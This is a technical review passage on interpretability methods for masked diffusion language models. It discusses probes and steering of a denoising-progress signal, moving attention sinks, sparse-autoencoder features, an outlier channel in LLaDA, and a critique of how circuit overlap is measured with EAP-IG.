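In *Induction in Both Directions*, the study that identified the bidirectional induction circuit, Catruna and Radoi (2026) looked for this signal in the same small attention-only models. They fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, to predict the mask fraction of the whole sequence from the residual stream at one position. On the input embeddings, the probe's R² (the share of the variation it explains) was about 0, since one token contains no information about the others. After the first attention layer, R² was between 0.82 and 0.91 in all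 six models, at both masked and visible positions.

One attention layer is enough for this in principle. Suppose a head attends equally to every position. In the first layer all masks have the same embedding, so, leaving position aside, they all supply the same value $v_{\text{mask}}$. If $f$ is the mask fraction and $\bar v_{\text{vis}}$ the average value of the visible tokens, the head collects

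$$f\, v_{\text{mask}} + (1-f)\,\bar v_{\text{vis}}.$$

The first term grows in proportion to $f$, so a linear probe can recover $f$. This is the simplest candidate mechanism, but it is unconfirmed because Catruna and Radoi did not trace which heads compute the mask fraction.

To test whether the models use the signal, the researchers kept the visible tokens around a blank fixed and added masks far away. The entropy of the prediction at the blank, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability, rose by between 0.29 and 0.45 nats. This result alone doesn't show that the models use the signal, because the extra masks also hide words that might have helped the prediction.

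A patch gives better evidence. Catruna and Radoi took the direction in the residual stream that encodes the mask fraction and copied only that component from a heavily masked run into a lightly masked one, at the same position. If $u$ is a vector of length 1 along that direction, the patched state is

$$r_{\text{low}} + \big[(r_{\text{high}} - r_{\text{low}})\cdot u\big]\,u.$$

The patch recovered between 13 and 88% of the entropy gap between the two runs across models, with a mean of about 40%, while a random direction of equal size had little effect. Catruna and Radoi expected only partial recovery, because they changed one position and later layers can recompute the true mask fraction from the others.

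### The same signal in LLaDA and Dream

*Subliminal Clocks* (Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues, 2026) found a similar signal in Dream and in LLaDA-1.5, a later version of LLaDA. The paper defined progress as the share of the answer already filled in, from 0 at the start of generation to 1 at the end. For each layer, the researchers trained a small neural network to predict progress from the hidden state at a single position. In LLaDA, R² stayed above 0.5 in every layer. Both masked and filled positions worked, though masked ones gave slightly better predictions.

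Linear probes did well in the early and middle layers but were no better than guessing the average in the last layers. The nonlinear probes still recovered much of the signal until close to the end, so the information was present in a form that a weighted sum could not extract. A researcher using only linear probes would wrongly conclude that the signal disappears in deep layers.

To change the signal, Rulli and colleagues divided progress into 100 bins and averaged the hidden states in each bin, separately for each layer. Averaging over many texts removes most of what is particular to any one of them. Write $\mu_a$ for the average at progress $a$ and $\mu_b$ for the average at progress $b$. To make a state $r_i$ at progress $a$ resemble one at progress $b$, they replaced it with

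$$\tilde r_i = r_i - \mu_a + \mu_b,$$

and did so at every position. As a control they added a random vector with the same length as $\mu_b - \mu_a$. They drew it from a distribution with the same covariance as the real activations, so that it pointed in directions in which the activations normally vary.

In layer 29 of LLaDA and layer 25 of Dream, moving the signal towards the end of generation made the predictions more confident and lowered their entropy. Moving it towards the start did the opposite. The change in the output distribution grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved. Random vectors changed the output about half as much, with no consistent effect on confidence. For LLaDA, the pattern was the same with answers of 64 and 128 tokens.

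The signal is also low-dimensional. Within a layer, a single direction captured most of the variation among the 100 averages, often more than 90%. Steering with just the top two directions reproduced the full effect. Steering with only the part outside those two directions, rescaled to the original length, produced incoherent effects.

The averages have one weakness as a measure of progress alone. They pool masked and filled positions, and the mixture changes as generation proceeds:

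$$\mu_a = (1-a)\,\mu_a^{\text{mask}} + a\,\mu_a^{\text{fill}}.$$

Even if the average masked state and the average filled state never changed, the difference $\mu_b - \mu_a$ would equal $(b-a)(\mu^{\text{fill}} - \mu^{\text{mask}})$, which points from the average masked state to the average filled state. Adding it to a masked position would make that position look more like a filled one, which could raise confidence by itself. The probes trained only on masked positions show that a progress signal exists apart from the changing mix of masked and filled positions, but the steering results may reflect both. Computing separate averages for masked and filled positions would distinguish the two effects.

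### Separating progress from content in a patch

Suppose a researcher copies the state at position $i$ from a step with progress $a$ into a step with progress $b$. If $c_i$ stands for whatever remains of a state after subtracting its step's average, the patch changes the residual stream by

$$r_i^{(a)} - r_i^{(b)} = \big(c_i^{(a)} - c_i^{(b)}\big) + \big(\mu_a - \mu_b\big).$$

The first bracket contains the difference in content, and the second contains the difference in progress. Standard patching scores cannot separate them. For example, if the clean logit difference is 4, the corrupted one is −2, and the patch only makes the model less confident by halving every logit, then the corrupted difference becomes −1 and the normalised effect is (−1 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.17. The patch appears to have closed a sixth of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs, although it supplied no information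 about the answer.

Uniform rescaling of this kind cannot change the sign of a logit difference, so if a patch makes the right answer overtake the wrong one, it has done more than change confidence. In Dream at least, however, the real progress signal affects more than confidence, because it is also tied to which tokens are likely late in generation. When Rulli and colleagues pushed Dream's signal to the end of generation, its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 68.8% to 23.1%. Many of the failed answers contained an end-of-sequence token near the beginning, and the model filled the rest of the answer with more of them. LLaDA's accuracy stayed between 81.0% and 84.1% for every target, against 84.3% without steering.

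Matching the number of masks is the cleanest control within a single step. If the corrupted prompt swaps one word for another, both runs have the same masked positions, and the difference in denoising progress largely cancels. If it replaces a word with a mask, the researcher can mask an unrelated word in the clean prompt to make the counts equal. When Catruna and Radoi varied which neighbours of a masked position were visible, they added distant masks so that every condition had the same total.

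The number of masks differs between steps by design, but a researcher can still build a matched input by taking the text from the later step and masking unrelated words until the counts agree. This input may never occur during generation, but it resembles the randomly masked text the model was trained on. However, the extra masks remove context, and a word that seemed unrelated may matter.

Subtracting the step average avoids changing the text. Before inserting the state from progress $a$, the researcher replaces it with $r_i^{(a)} - \mu_a + \mu_b$, the formula Rulli and colleagues used for steering. This removes the average difference in progress while keeping the content. The averages have to come from the same layer as the patch, especially in Dream, where the progress directions agree only within three blocks of layers (1 to 6, 7 to 20 and 21 to 27). They should also be computed separately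 for masked and filled positions. Otherwise, the correction works poorly when a position is filled in one run and masked in the other. Because progress and content overlap, the subtraction may also remove some real content, such as a tendency to end the answer.

Comparing a patch with random vectors of matched length tests only whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. It cannot show whether the effect came from content or from progress, since a patch carrying either could have a larger effect than a random vector. To separate the two, a researcher could insert $\mu_a - \mu_b$ alone and measure how much of the effect it reproduces, or insert a state from an unrelated prompt at the same progress. If a state from the prompt about the Louvre restores "Paris" and a state from a prompt about cooking does not, progress is unlikely to be the reason.

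### Why an early patch may appear to do nothing

When Rulli and colleagues steered the progress signal in shallow layers, the effects were hardly distinguishable from those of random vectors. To test whether this meant the early signal doesn't matter, they changed the signal at layer 6 of LLaDA and applied their probes to every layer after it. The gap between the steered and unsteered readings was large at first but shrank with depth as the later layers undid the change. By the last layers, it had almost vanished for most targets.

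They can do so because steering adds the same vector at every position, which leaves the differences between masked and filled positions intact, so later heads can count the masks again. Rulli and colleagues also found that attention and the MLP write progress vectors that point in nearly opposite directions. They suggest this may help with the correction.

The repair has limits. When an intervention pushed the signal to the very end of generation during an early denoising step, the gap persisted as far as layer 31. At later steps, the first few layers after the intervention suppressed most of it. A patch that looks effective at one step can therefore look useless at another, even at the same layer.

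When patching an early layer doesn't change the output, the model may have repaired the patched signal in later layers, or it may not be using that signal there. The output alone can't distinguish these cases, but probes in the later layers can help. If the signal starts far from its original value and drifts back, the model has repaired it. If it stays displaced through the last layer and the output doesn't change, the model probably isn't using it there. A researcher can also reapply the patch at every later layer to prevent the model from restoring the original value, or patch a deeper layer, where fewer layers remain to correct it.

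The same caution plausibly applies to content. When a patch corrupts the state at one word, other positions may still hold information about that word and pass it back through attention. Any position can do this in a masked diffusion model, whereas only later positions can in an autoregressive model.

### Attention sinks that move

The tokens that attention heads attend to also change during generation. In autoregressive models, one token at the start of the text, called an attention sink, usually receives far more attention than its meaning would justify. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) recounts the usual explanation, which is that the softmax forces each head to distribute a full unit of attention even when no token is a match, and an early token is a convenient place to put it because every position can attend to it.

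Masked diffusion models also have attention sinks, but many of them move between denoising steps. In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models*, Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues (2025) measured the average attention each token received in each head at each denoising step, and counted a token as a sink when its average was far above the rest. In LLaDA, sinks often formed on punctuation, line breaks and end-of-sequence tokens, stayed for several steps and then vanished, though one lasted only a single step. In Dream, sinks tended to start at the rightmost mask and shift left as the sampler filled in the text. MMaDA, a multimodal relative of LLaDA, had fewer sinks, and they mostly stayed in place.

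Dai and colleagues call the movement of attention peaks between denoising steps "attention floating". In the first layer of LLaDA, on one question that required combining several documents, the most attended position was around 17 until step 14, then 34, and 46 after step 26. In the last layer, the peaks were sparser and at different positions. The most attended tokens in LLaDA and Dream also received a smaller share of the total attention than the first token does in Llama or Qwen.

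They trace the pull of these tokens to the match between query and key, which they split as

$$q\cdot k = \lVert q\rVert\,\lVert k\rVert\cos\theta.$$

In the middle layers, the favoured positions score highly because the vectors are long and point in similar directions. After about layer 20, the product of the lengths is smaller at these positions than elsewhere, so their advantage comes from direction alone.

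Dai and colleagues connect attention floating with how well these models use retrieved documents. Adding documents raised LLaDA's average score on knowledge questions by 25.7 points and Dream's by 13.2, compared with 7.4 for Llama and 9.6 for Qwen. When they moved the relevant document within the prompt, LLaDA's main flow of attention moved with the document, while Llama's stayed at the start. The evidence is only suggestive because they did not test whether the gains would disappear if the attention were kept from moving.

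Rulli and colleagues did intervene in their 2025 study. They found the strongest sinks at one step and blocked all attention to them at the next. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems solved.

| Model | No sinks blocked | 1 blocked | 5 blocked | 10 blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-7B | 82 | 79 | 78 | 75 |
| LLaDA-8B | 76 | 75 | 73 | 55 |
| MMaDA-8B | 54 | 53 | 54 | 37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

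Blocking one sink made Llama, the autoregressive model, fail almost completely. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers chose Llama's sinks using only the last token's attention. In the diffusion models, the block would also have missed any sink that moved between the two steps. But MMaDA's sinks rarely move, and blocking one lowered its score by only one point, so sink movement is unlikely to fully explain the difference from Llama.

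Rulli and colleagues suggest that the sampler reduces the effect of blocking a sink. Blocking makes some predictions less confident, so the sampler leaves those positions masked and the model predicts them again in a later step. If they are right, a patching experiment on a single forward pass could show that a sink has a large effect, even though blocking it hardly changes the finished text.

### Can a position still label a head?

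Attention in these models is often stable between denoising steps. *SparseD* (2025), a method for speeding up inference, relies on the observation that each head in LLaDA and Dream has its own attention pattern, which stays similar across steps with rare exceptions. *Beyond Fully Random Masking* (2026) reports the same stability for final-layer attention averaged over heads, where most tokens attend mainly to themselves and their immediate neighbours. *Step-dLLM* (2026) reports that attention was very similar within steps 29 to 31 and within steps 39 to 41, but changed abruptly at a few transition steps.

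These findings are compatible if heads follow the same general rules while the tokens that attract the most attention change. A previous-token head still attends one position to the left of each token, while a head that attends to the latest line break will favour different positions as new line breaks appear.

A label such as "attends to position 17" is valid only for a particular step. Averaging attention over steps can make the description less accurate. Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its attention on position 17 for fourteen steps and then 0.9 on position 34 for twelve. Its averages, about 0.48 and 0.42, would make the head appear to divide its attention between the two positions, although it doesn't do so at any step.

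Relative position is a safer label for attention heads. Catruna and Radoi identified previous-token and next-token heads by their offset from the blank and confirmed their role by ablation. *Global Context Guidance for Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) uses a coarser measure, the attention-weighted average distance between a token and the tokens it attends to. It averages this distance over steps and compares the resulting ranking of heads between texts. This can separate local heads from global ones, but it can't separate a previous-token head from a next-token head, because both have an average distance of 1.

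Sinks can move between denoising steps, so a property of the token identifies them better than position does. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) found that the moving sink consistently has the smallest norm (vector length) of any token, as sinks do in autoregressive models. A researcher could use the norm to find the sink again at each step.

Token type is a less reliable guide because the results depend on the counting method. Rulli and colleagues found that mask tokens made up about 37% of the sinks in LLaDA. Dai and colleagues found that mask tokens made up only 2% of what they call floating tokens, while line breaks made up 61%. The first study examined each head separately, while the second averaged attention over heads before looking for peaks, which can hide a sink that appears in only a few heads.

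Some heads also need two labels at the same step, one for masked positions and one for filled positions. In LLaDA's deepest layers, Rulli and colleagues found heads in which masked positions attend to one sink and filled positions to another. As the sampler fills a position, that position gradually switches from the first sink to the second. Averaging over all positions would again give a pattern that neither group follows, so it makes sense to score heads separately for masked and filled positions.

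Shifts in attention sinks between denoising steps make it riskier to patch attention weights from one step into another. If a head's sink has moved from position 17 to position 34, the old weights direct its attention back to position 17, where the token may now have a different role. The patch then tests an attention pattern that the head would not have produced at that step.

### Features under different unmasking orders

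The order in which a model unmasks tokens affects both the text it produces and how its activations change between steps. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary (about 16,000 in this study). Researchers call these directions features, and many respond to a recognisable pattern, such as mentions of the Internet of Things. Wang and colleagues trained autoencoders on six layers each of Dream and LLaDA, with separate versions for masked and visible positions.

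Dream attempted 800 GSM8K problems, filling in one token at each of 128 steps. It solved 8% when it filled in tokens in random order, 56% when it started with the predictions that had the widest margin between the top two candidates, and 59% when it started with those of lowest entropy.

At each position, the overlap between two consecutive steps is the number of features in both sets of strongest features divided by the number in either set. If the top four features are A, B, C and D at one step and A, B, C and E at the next, the overlap is 3/5, or 0.6. When the sampler filled positions in random order, the features changed little from step to step. With the two confidence-based orders, features at masked positions changed more at first and then settled quickly, while deep-layer features at filled positions kept changing. The single strongest feature mostly stayed the same under all three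 orders, both before and after the sampler filled the position.

Wang and colleagues suggest that these dynamics could help predict which orders work well, but the evidence so far is only a correlation. The random order produced mostly wrong answers, so its features may have behaved differently because of the bad text rather than the order. Forcing the model to produce the same text in different orders would separate these two explanations.

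The result matters for patching even without that explanation. The word "Paris" can stay in the text for fifty steps while its deep-layer state keeps changing, so there is no single clean activation for "Paris" to store and reuse. A patch from one step to another may transfer the strongest feature correctly and still bring in weaker features that belong to a different stage of the text.

The number of steps also changes what a repeated intervention does. Wang and colleagues added a feature's direction to Dream's residual stream at every step to push the text towards a concept. A score combining concept and fluency reached 0.38 in their best setting, which used Dream's deepest layer, compared with 0.15 for the best layer in Qwen2.5. In one set of examples, steering towards words about bounds and limits over ten steps produced a text that kept repeating them. With the same strength over fifty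 steps, the text mentioned a limit only once.

Replacing an activation with its reconstruction from the autoencoder's features can also affect the model's predictions. In early layers of the diffusion models, this sometimes lowered the prediction loss, but the effect was absent or much weaker in autoregressive models. Researchers who patch individual features should compare the result with a run that uses the unpatched reconstruction. Otherwise, they may mistake an improvement caused by the autoencoder for an effect of the feature.

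### A near-constant outlier in LLaDA

One large component of LLaDA's activations hardly depends on the input. In *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models*, Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu (2026) found that channel 3848, one of the thousands of numbers that make up the residual stream, is very large at every position through roughly the first half of the layers, up to five times as large as the next-largest outlier. Masking part of the text barely affects this pattern, and they compare the channel to a constant bias.

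Removing LLaDA's largest channel lowered its accuracy on a small subset of GSM8K from 83% to 0%. It answered one problem about buying glasses by repeating the word "buy". Removing the largest channel in Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy by only 4 points.

A component can be essential without carrying any information about the prompt, and layer normalisation may be the reason in this case. Suppose the outlier has size 5 and everything else, the useful part, has size 1. The total length is $\sqrt{26}$, about 5.1, so rescaling to length 1 shrinks the useful part to about 0.2. Without the outlier, the useful part would have size 1 after rescaling, five times what the next layer normally receives. Conzelmann and colleagues do not determine the channel's function.

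They did not find the pattern in Dream, whose layers still resemble those of Qwen2.5. A 160-million-parameter diffusion model they trained also lacked the outlier, as they expected at that size. It did share a milder trait with LLaDA, in that its early layers were more similar to one another than those of a matching autoregressive model trained on the same data. The average similarity was 0.88 in the diffusion model and 0.82 in the autoregressive one.

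The outlier in channel 3848 can distort several common measurements in LLaDA's early layers, including cosine similarity. If two states share a component of size 5 and their remaining parts are unrelated and of size 1, their similarity is 25/26, or about 0.96, so activations from different steps can look almost identical even when their content is different. Excluding the channel before comparing them gives a similarity that better reflects that content.

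The outlier also affects the choice of ablation. Setting a whole early-layer state to zero removes the outlier along with the content, so the resulting collapse cannot be used to infer what the state contained. Swapping in a state from another prompt or step leaves the outlier nearly unchanged, because both states have it. Noise must also be scaled with the outlier in mind. In the example above, noise scaled to a tenth of the state's total length is half the size of the part that varies with the text.

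## Comparing circuits before and after conversion to diffusion

Kong and colleagues used EAP-IG to compare Dream and DiffuLLaMA with the autoregressive models they were converted from, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-2-7B. They conclude that the converted models keep much of the original circuit on tasks that suit left-to-right prediction, but form a new one, concentrated in the early layers, on tasks that need planning. Both pairs show a large shift towards early layers. The evidence that planning causes this shift is weaker, and the overlap scores depend too much on the details of the method to show how much of a circuit was kept.

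### Four tasks

| Task | Example, with the answer in italics | Prompts | Denoising steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | John and Mary went to the store. John gave a toy to *Mary* | 500 | 1 |
| Greater-than | The movie was released in the year 1975. It became popular in the year *1976* | 1,000 | 2 |
| Countdown | Target: 24. Numbers: 4, 6, 8. Equation: *6 × (8 − 4)* | 500 | 12 or 13 |
| Semantic infilling | The chef chopped the *fresh vegetables* and added them to the boiling soup | 100 | 3 or 4 |

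The number of steps equals the number of tokens in the answer. Where the table gives two values, the lower is for Dream and the higher is for DiffuLLaMA, whose tokenizer splits the text differently.

Kong and colleagues call the first two tasks local and the last two global. To support this division, they measured how much the words to the right of a token reduce Dream's uncertainty about it:

$$H(x_i \mid x_{<i}) - H(x_i \mid x_{\neq i}).$$

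On Countdown, Dream's prediction had higher entropy given only the earlier tokens than given all the other tokens, which was not the case on the indirect-object task.

This measure is an imperfect test of planning. In Countdown, the target comes before the equation, so both models have access to it. Qwen lacks only the later part of the equation, which is also blank for Dream when it starts generating. The entropy difference therefore includes help from tokens that Dream has yet to produce. In the infilling task, by contrast, the soup is in the prompt from the start, but when the sentence is in its normal order, the causal mask prevents Qwen from using it to predict "fresh vegetables". The two circuits would therefore have to differ somewhat even if diffusion training had no effect on Dream's planning.

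### Keeping the same blanks in both runs

In a masked diffusion model, the clean and corrupted inputs could differ in their mask positions as well as their words. Kong and colleagues gave both runs the same mask positions, unmasking schedule and number of steps, so that only the visible context differs. In the indirect-object example, the corruption could change the second "John" to "Mary", which changes the answer but not the position of the mask.

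An extra mask in the corrupted run would confound EAP-IG just as it confounds ordinary patching. An edge that carries only information about the fraction of masked tokens could get a high score and appear to be part of the task circuit.

The extra mask would also affect the slopes, because EAP-IG computes them at blends of the two inputs. If both inputs have a mask at some position, every blend has one there as well:

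$$e_{\text{mask}} + \tfrac{k}{m}\,(e_{\text{mask}} - e_{\text{mask}}) = e_{\text{mask}}.$$

If one input has "John" and the other has a mask, the blends between them are part word and part mask. A blend of two names is also artificial, but it doesn't blur the distinction between visible and masked tokens that the model's training depends on.

Without a fixed schedule, Dream might fill the blanks of a corrupted prompt in a different order, so fixing the schedule excludes any effect that works through the order. Even with a fixed schedule, the two runs may contain different answer tokens once the sampler has filled some blanks, and later scores then reflect those differences as well as the original corruption.

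For answers of several tokens, Kong and colleagues computed a score $a_n(e)$ for each edge $e$ at each step $n$ and averaged over the $N$ steps:

$$\bar a(e) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} a_n(e).$$

Averaging scores across steps can rank an edge that matters a little at every step above one that matters a lot at a single step. Over twelve steps, an edge that scores 6 once and 0 otherwise averages 0.5, so it ranks below an edge that scores 0.6 throughout. If the first edge determined the operator in a Countdown equation, the model might fail without it. Scores of opposite sign at different steps can also cancel.

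To support averaging, the researchers report that over 70% of the selected components recur between steps (an earlier version of the paper gave more than 90%). But they also found that the variation between steps lies mainly in the edges, which are the connections between components. The average may therefore describe the components fairly well but the edges poorly, and the researchers' main conclusion rests on a comparison that counts edges.

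### How much of the old circuit remains

To compare two models, Kong and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-scoring edges in each and computed the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of edges in both sets divided by the number in either. With $n$ shared edges, the overlap is

$$J = \frac{n}{2000 - n}.$$

They also ranked heads and MLPs by the total score of their edges and compared the top 100 in each model. The table shows approximate counts calculated from their overlap scores. The last column shows the number of matches among the 30 strongest edges they list for each model.

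| Pair and task | Edge overlap | Shared edges, of 1,000 | Shared components, of 100 | Shared edges, of the top 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen and Dream, indirect object | 0.193 | 324 | 19 | 3 |
| Qwen and Dream, Countdown | 0.008 | 16 | 17 | 12 |
| LLaMA-2 and DiffuLLaMA, indirect object | 0.088 | 162 | 22 | 20 |
| LLaMA-2 and DiffuLLaMA, Countdown | 0.032 | 62 | 15 | 3 |

The edge overlaps support the conclusion that conversion changes the Countdown circuit more, but even the lowest overlap is above chance. Qwen has about 936,000 edges by the counting method that gives 32,491 for GPT-2 small, so two random sets of 1,000 edges would share about one. The component overlaps differ much less between tasks. Qwen and Dream share 19 components in the circuit described as "largely preserved" and 17 in the one described as "abandoned".

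The order of the tasks by overlap is reversed when only the strongest edges of Qwen and Dream are compared. On Countdown, the two models share 12 of their top 30 edges, and eight of those 12 run directly from late heads and MLPs to the logits. Dream seems to have kept part of Qwen's output stage while adding new connections in the first layers. The full lists of 1,000 edges add only about four more matches, so almost all of the agreement on Countdown is in the top 30.

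On the indirect-object task, where the circuit reportedly survived conversion, Qwen and Dream share three of their 30 strongest edges. Eighteen of Qwen's 30 connect late attention heads to the logits, whereas 19 of Dream's connect one MLP to another. Whether Dream kept the circuit therefore depends on how many of the top-ranked edges one compares. The LLaMA pair fits the original conclusion far better, sharing 20 edges on the indirect-object task and three on Countdown.

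The other main measure, the centre of gravity, is the average layer of the circuit, weighted by attribution:

$$\text{CoG} = \frac{\sum_l l\,A_l}{\sum_l A_l},$$

where $A_l$ is the total EAP-IG score of the components in layer $l$. On Countdown, the centre moved from layer 16.5 in Qwen to 4.8 in Dream. On indirect objects, it moved slightly later, from 17.5 to 20.4. DiffuLLaMA's centre on Countdown was 5.3, while LLaMA-2's was near the middle of the network.

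Dream's centre is at layer 4.8, but none of its 30 strongest Countdown edges begins or ends in layers 2 to 20. Fourteen are in layers 0 and 1, and the other sixteen connect layers 21 to 27 with each other or with the logits. A centre of 4.8 could come from four-fifths of the attribution at layer 0 and one-fifth at layer 24. In DiffuLLaMA, half of the 30 strongest Countdown edges start from a single MLP in layer 1, so that MLP may account for much of the model's shift.

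### Planning, or filling many blanks?

The tasks also differ in their number of blanks, which could produce the early shift without any planning. On the indirect-object task, Dream's input is the whole prompt followed by one blank. Dream predicts each token from the position before it, so the answer comes from the visible word "to", as in Qwen, and little of the computation has to change.

In Countdown, Dream starts with twelve blanks. It can predict the first from a visible token, but the other eleven only from positions that hold a mask. Some early head must bring information to those positions before later layers can use it, as the first-layer heads do in the small models that Catruna and Radoi studied. Dream's new Countdown edges seem suited to this, since most of them run from the embeddings into the heads of layer 0 or from those heads to the first MLP.

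How much this matters depends on the unmasking order and which blanks the loss includes. If Dream filled the equation strictly from left to right, and the loss covered only the next token, each prediction would come from a visible position, though attention would still have to handle the remaining masks. A twelve-token copying task would separate the two explanations, because it has as many blanks as Countdown but needs no planning. If Dream's centre also fell to layer 5 on this task, the blanks would be the more likely cause.

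Kong and colleagues checked whether the number of denoising steps affects the result, but not on Countdown, the task with the most steps and the largest shift. Their step-count table lists Dream's centre for semantic infilling as 10.57 and 10.65, which are close enough to suggest that the step count hardly matters for that task. But their main table lists 3.8 for the same model and task. The paper doesn't explain this gap of almost seven layers, which is more than half the size of the Countdown shift. If the higher values are right, infilling resembles Countdown much less than the main table suggests.

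### Removing the early components

High attribution doesn't prove that Dream needs its early components, so Kong and colleagues set them to zero. This made Dream's accuracy on Countdown collapse from a baseline of 91.2%. They also ran control ablations, and concluded that the early pathways are strictly necessary for global planning.

The experiment gives better evidence that these components are necessary than that they are necessary for planning. Every later layer depends on the output of the first layers, so damage there could make Dream fail at any task. The most relevant control would be to zero the same components on the indirect-object task. If Dream could still name Mary, the components would at least be specific to something that Countdown requires.

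The paper also doesn't specify which problems the 91.2% baseline was measured on. Dream solves 47.7% of the full Countdown set, and it would score 100% on a set restricted to problems that both Qwen and Dream solve, so the baseline matches neither. The collapse may be just as severe on any of these sets, but readers can't tell whether the ablation and the circuit analysis used the same problems.

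Replacing activations with zeros can make faithfulness scores misleading. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, edited a known circuit to make pairs of equally large circuits, and checked whether the circuit with the higher faithfulness score in each pair was also better at reproducing the model's behaviour on new prompts. On the greater-than task, the worse circuit scored higher in 4.4% of pairs when they replaced signals from outside the circuit with activations from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they used zeros. In the pairs misranked with zeros, the higher-scoring circuit was worse by 25.5 percentage points on average.

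They call the cause context distortion: the remaining components receive inputs unlike those in normal operation and so compute something different. The Countdown ablation has the same problem, although it removed the early part and kept the rest, while their tests kept a circuit and replaced everything else. Replacing Dream's early activations with those from a different Countdown problem would be less disruptive, because Dream would still receive the signals that mark an arithmetic task with twelve blanks and only the numbers would be wrong.

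### Does conversion spread the work more widely?

Kong and colleagues also argue that diffusion training replaces a few specialised components with many that each contribute a little. They used the logit lens, which multiplies a component's output by the model's final matrix to show which tokens the component promotes. On the indirect object task, several late heads in Qwen promote names such as Dan or Ben, while two prominent MLPs in Dream promote "Browser" and "Kremlin".

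For each component, they compared the names among its most favoured tokens with the other tokens. Their score is the logarithm of the ratio of average exponentiated logits, names to other tokens. The median was 0.90 in Qwen and 0.89 in LLaMA-2, so names had about 2.4 times the weight of other tokens. It fell to 0.31 in Dream and 0.05 in DiffuLLaMA, ratios of about 1.4 and 1.05. Names made up more of the top ten tokens in Dream (13.2%) than in Qwen (7.9%), but Dream's components favoured them less strongly.

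On the greater-than task, Qwen mainly differs from the other three models. The average gap between a component's first and second choice was 3.11 logits in Qwen, 0.11 in LLaMA-2, 0.09 in Dream and 0.04 in DiffuLLaMA. LLaMA-2 is autoregressive, like Qwen, but its gap is much closer to Dream's. If diffusion training in general caused the weaker preferences, LLaMA-2 should look more like Qwen.

The gap also grows in proportion to the size of a component's output, even if the component's preferences stay the same. On the greater-than task, Qwen's MLP 26 had a mean logit of 198, compared with 7.6 for the same MLP in Dream. Part of the apparent loss of specialisation may therefore be a change of scale, and dividing each component's logits by the norm of its output would show how much. The result on names is better supported because it appears in both pairs, but that score also depends on scale.

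### What the overlap scores can bear

An overlap of 0.008 suggests near-total replacement only if circuits found in the same model on different prompt samples overlap much more. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) examines the finding that EAP-IG selects significantly different circuits when prompts are redrawn from the same distribution. Working with GPT-2 and Pythia models, it proposes a more stable variant and shows that different templates for the same task activate distinct circuits. For Countdown, the missing baseline is the overlap between circuits found in Qwen on two samples of problems. A fall to 0.008 after conversion would be dramatic from a baseline of 0.5, but if the baseline were 0.05, much of the difference would be due to instability in the method.

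Overlap scores also depend on the settings of the discovery method. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Peyrard and Portet (2025) changed how EAP-IG combines scores across prompts and what it uses as the replacement activation. On the greater-than task in an instruction-tuned Llama model, these changes reduced the overlap with a typical circuit for the same model and task to 0.086. Kong and colleagues interpret a similar overlap, 0.088 between LLaMA-2 and DiffuLLaMA on the indirect-object task, as reuse. Using the same settings for both models in a pair avoids this source of disagreement, but the absolute size of an overlap score is still hard to interpret.

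Kong and colleagues' data show a similar sensitivity. With a harder corruption, the overlap between Qwen and Dream on indirect objects rose from 0.193 to 0.390, although neither model had changed. This increase is slightly larger than the difference between indirect objects and Countdown in the main comparison. It is in the direction they would expect, since it makes the indirect-object circuit look better preserved. The ordering of the tasks may therefore be more reliable than any individual score.

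Some of the instability comes from the gradient estimate. Write $\Delta$ for the true effect of patching a component, $\hat\Delta$ for the estimate from the slope, and $\delta$ for the change in the activation. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, showed that the error is mostly

$$\Delta - \hat\Delta \approx \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H \delta,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope itself changes. Most of this curvature comes from the network after the component, so a researcher can't predict the error by examining the component alone.

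Integrated gradients reduce the error, but the benefit varies by task. On the indirect-object task in Qwen2.5-1.5B, Zhang and Wang found that the average error for the five most important components fell from 14.8% to 3.2% of the range of true effects. On the greater-than task in GPT-2, it fell only from 44.1% to 33.0%. They changed one head's activation at a time, whereas EAP-IG blends the whole input, so these error rates don't apply directly to Dream. They still suggest that attribution scores may be more accurate on one task than on another, which complicates a study that compares overlaps between tasks.

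Errors matter most near the cutoff. In GPT-2, Zhang and Wang found an attention head that ranked 7th by its true effect on the indirect-object task but 27th by plain attribution patching, so a top-20 list based on attribution patching would have omitted it. Edge overlap depends entirely on which edges make the list, so if many edges have similar scores around rank 1,000, small errors can replace many of them without any change in the mechanism. The centre of gravity is less sensitive to these errors, because swapping an edge for another in the same layers hardly moves it. Errors at the cutoff are therefore unlikely to explain a shift of nearly twelve layers, although a few very large scores in the first layers could.

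The 1,000 edges also form only part of the circuit. Kong and colleagues report a faithfulness of 0.6, so the edges recover about 60% of the behaviour. Two models could use the same set of routes and still yield different lists if the method picked different parts of it. Faithfulness scores are also imperfect. Among circuits that EAP-IG found in language models, Geng and colleagues found that the worse of two equally large circuits had the higher score in 24.4% of pairs, although the average loss was only 1.1 percentage points.

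The edges also don't record token positions, so an edge from one MLP to another counts as shared even if Qwen uses it at the last visible word and Dream uses it at a blank. The comparison can also understate overlap. If diffusion training moved a function from one head to its neighbour, every edge involving the original head would count as lost, even though the algorithm would be unchanged.

High overlap between two circuits wouldn't establish that they do the same thing. Hanna and colleagues looked for the smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90% of the components in the known indirect-object circuit of GPT-2 small, and its faithfulness was 0%. The equivalent circuit for the greater-than task reached 51%. On subject-verb agreement, the plain EAP circuit overlapped heavily with the results of real patching but performed badly, probably because it missed one crucial edge from the input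 to the first MLP.

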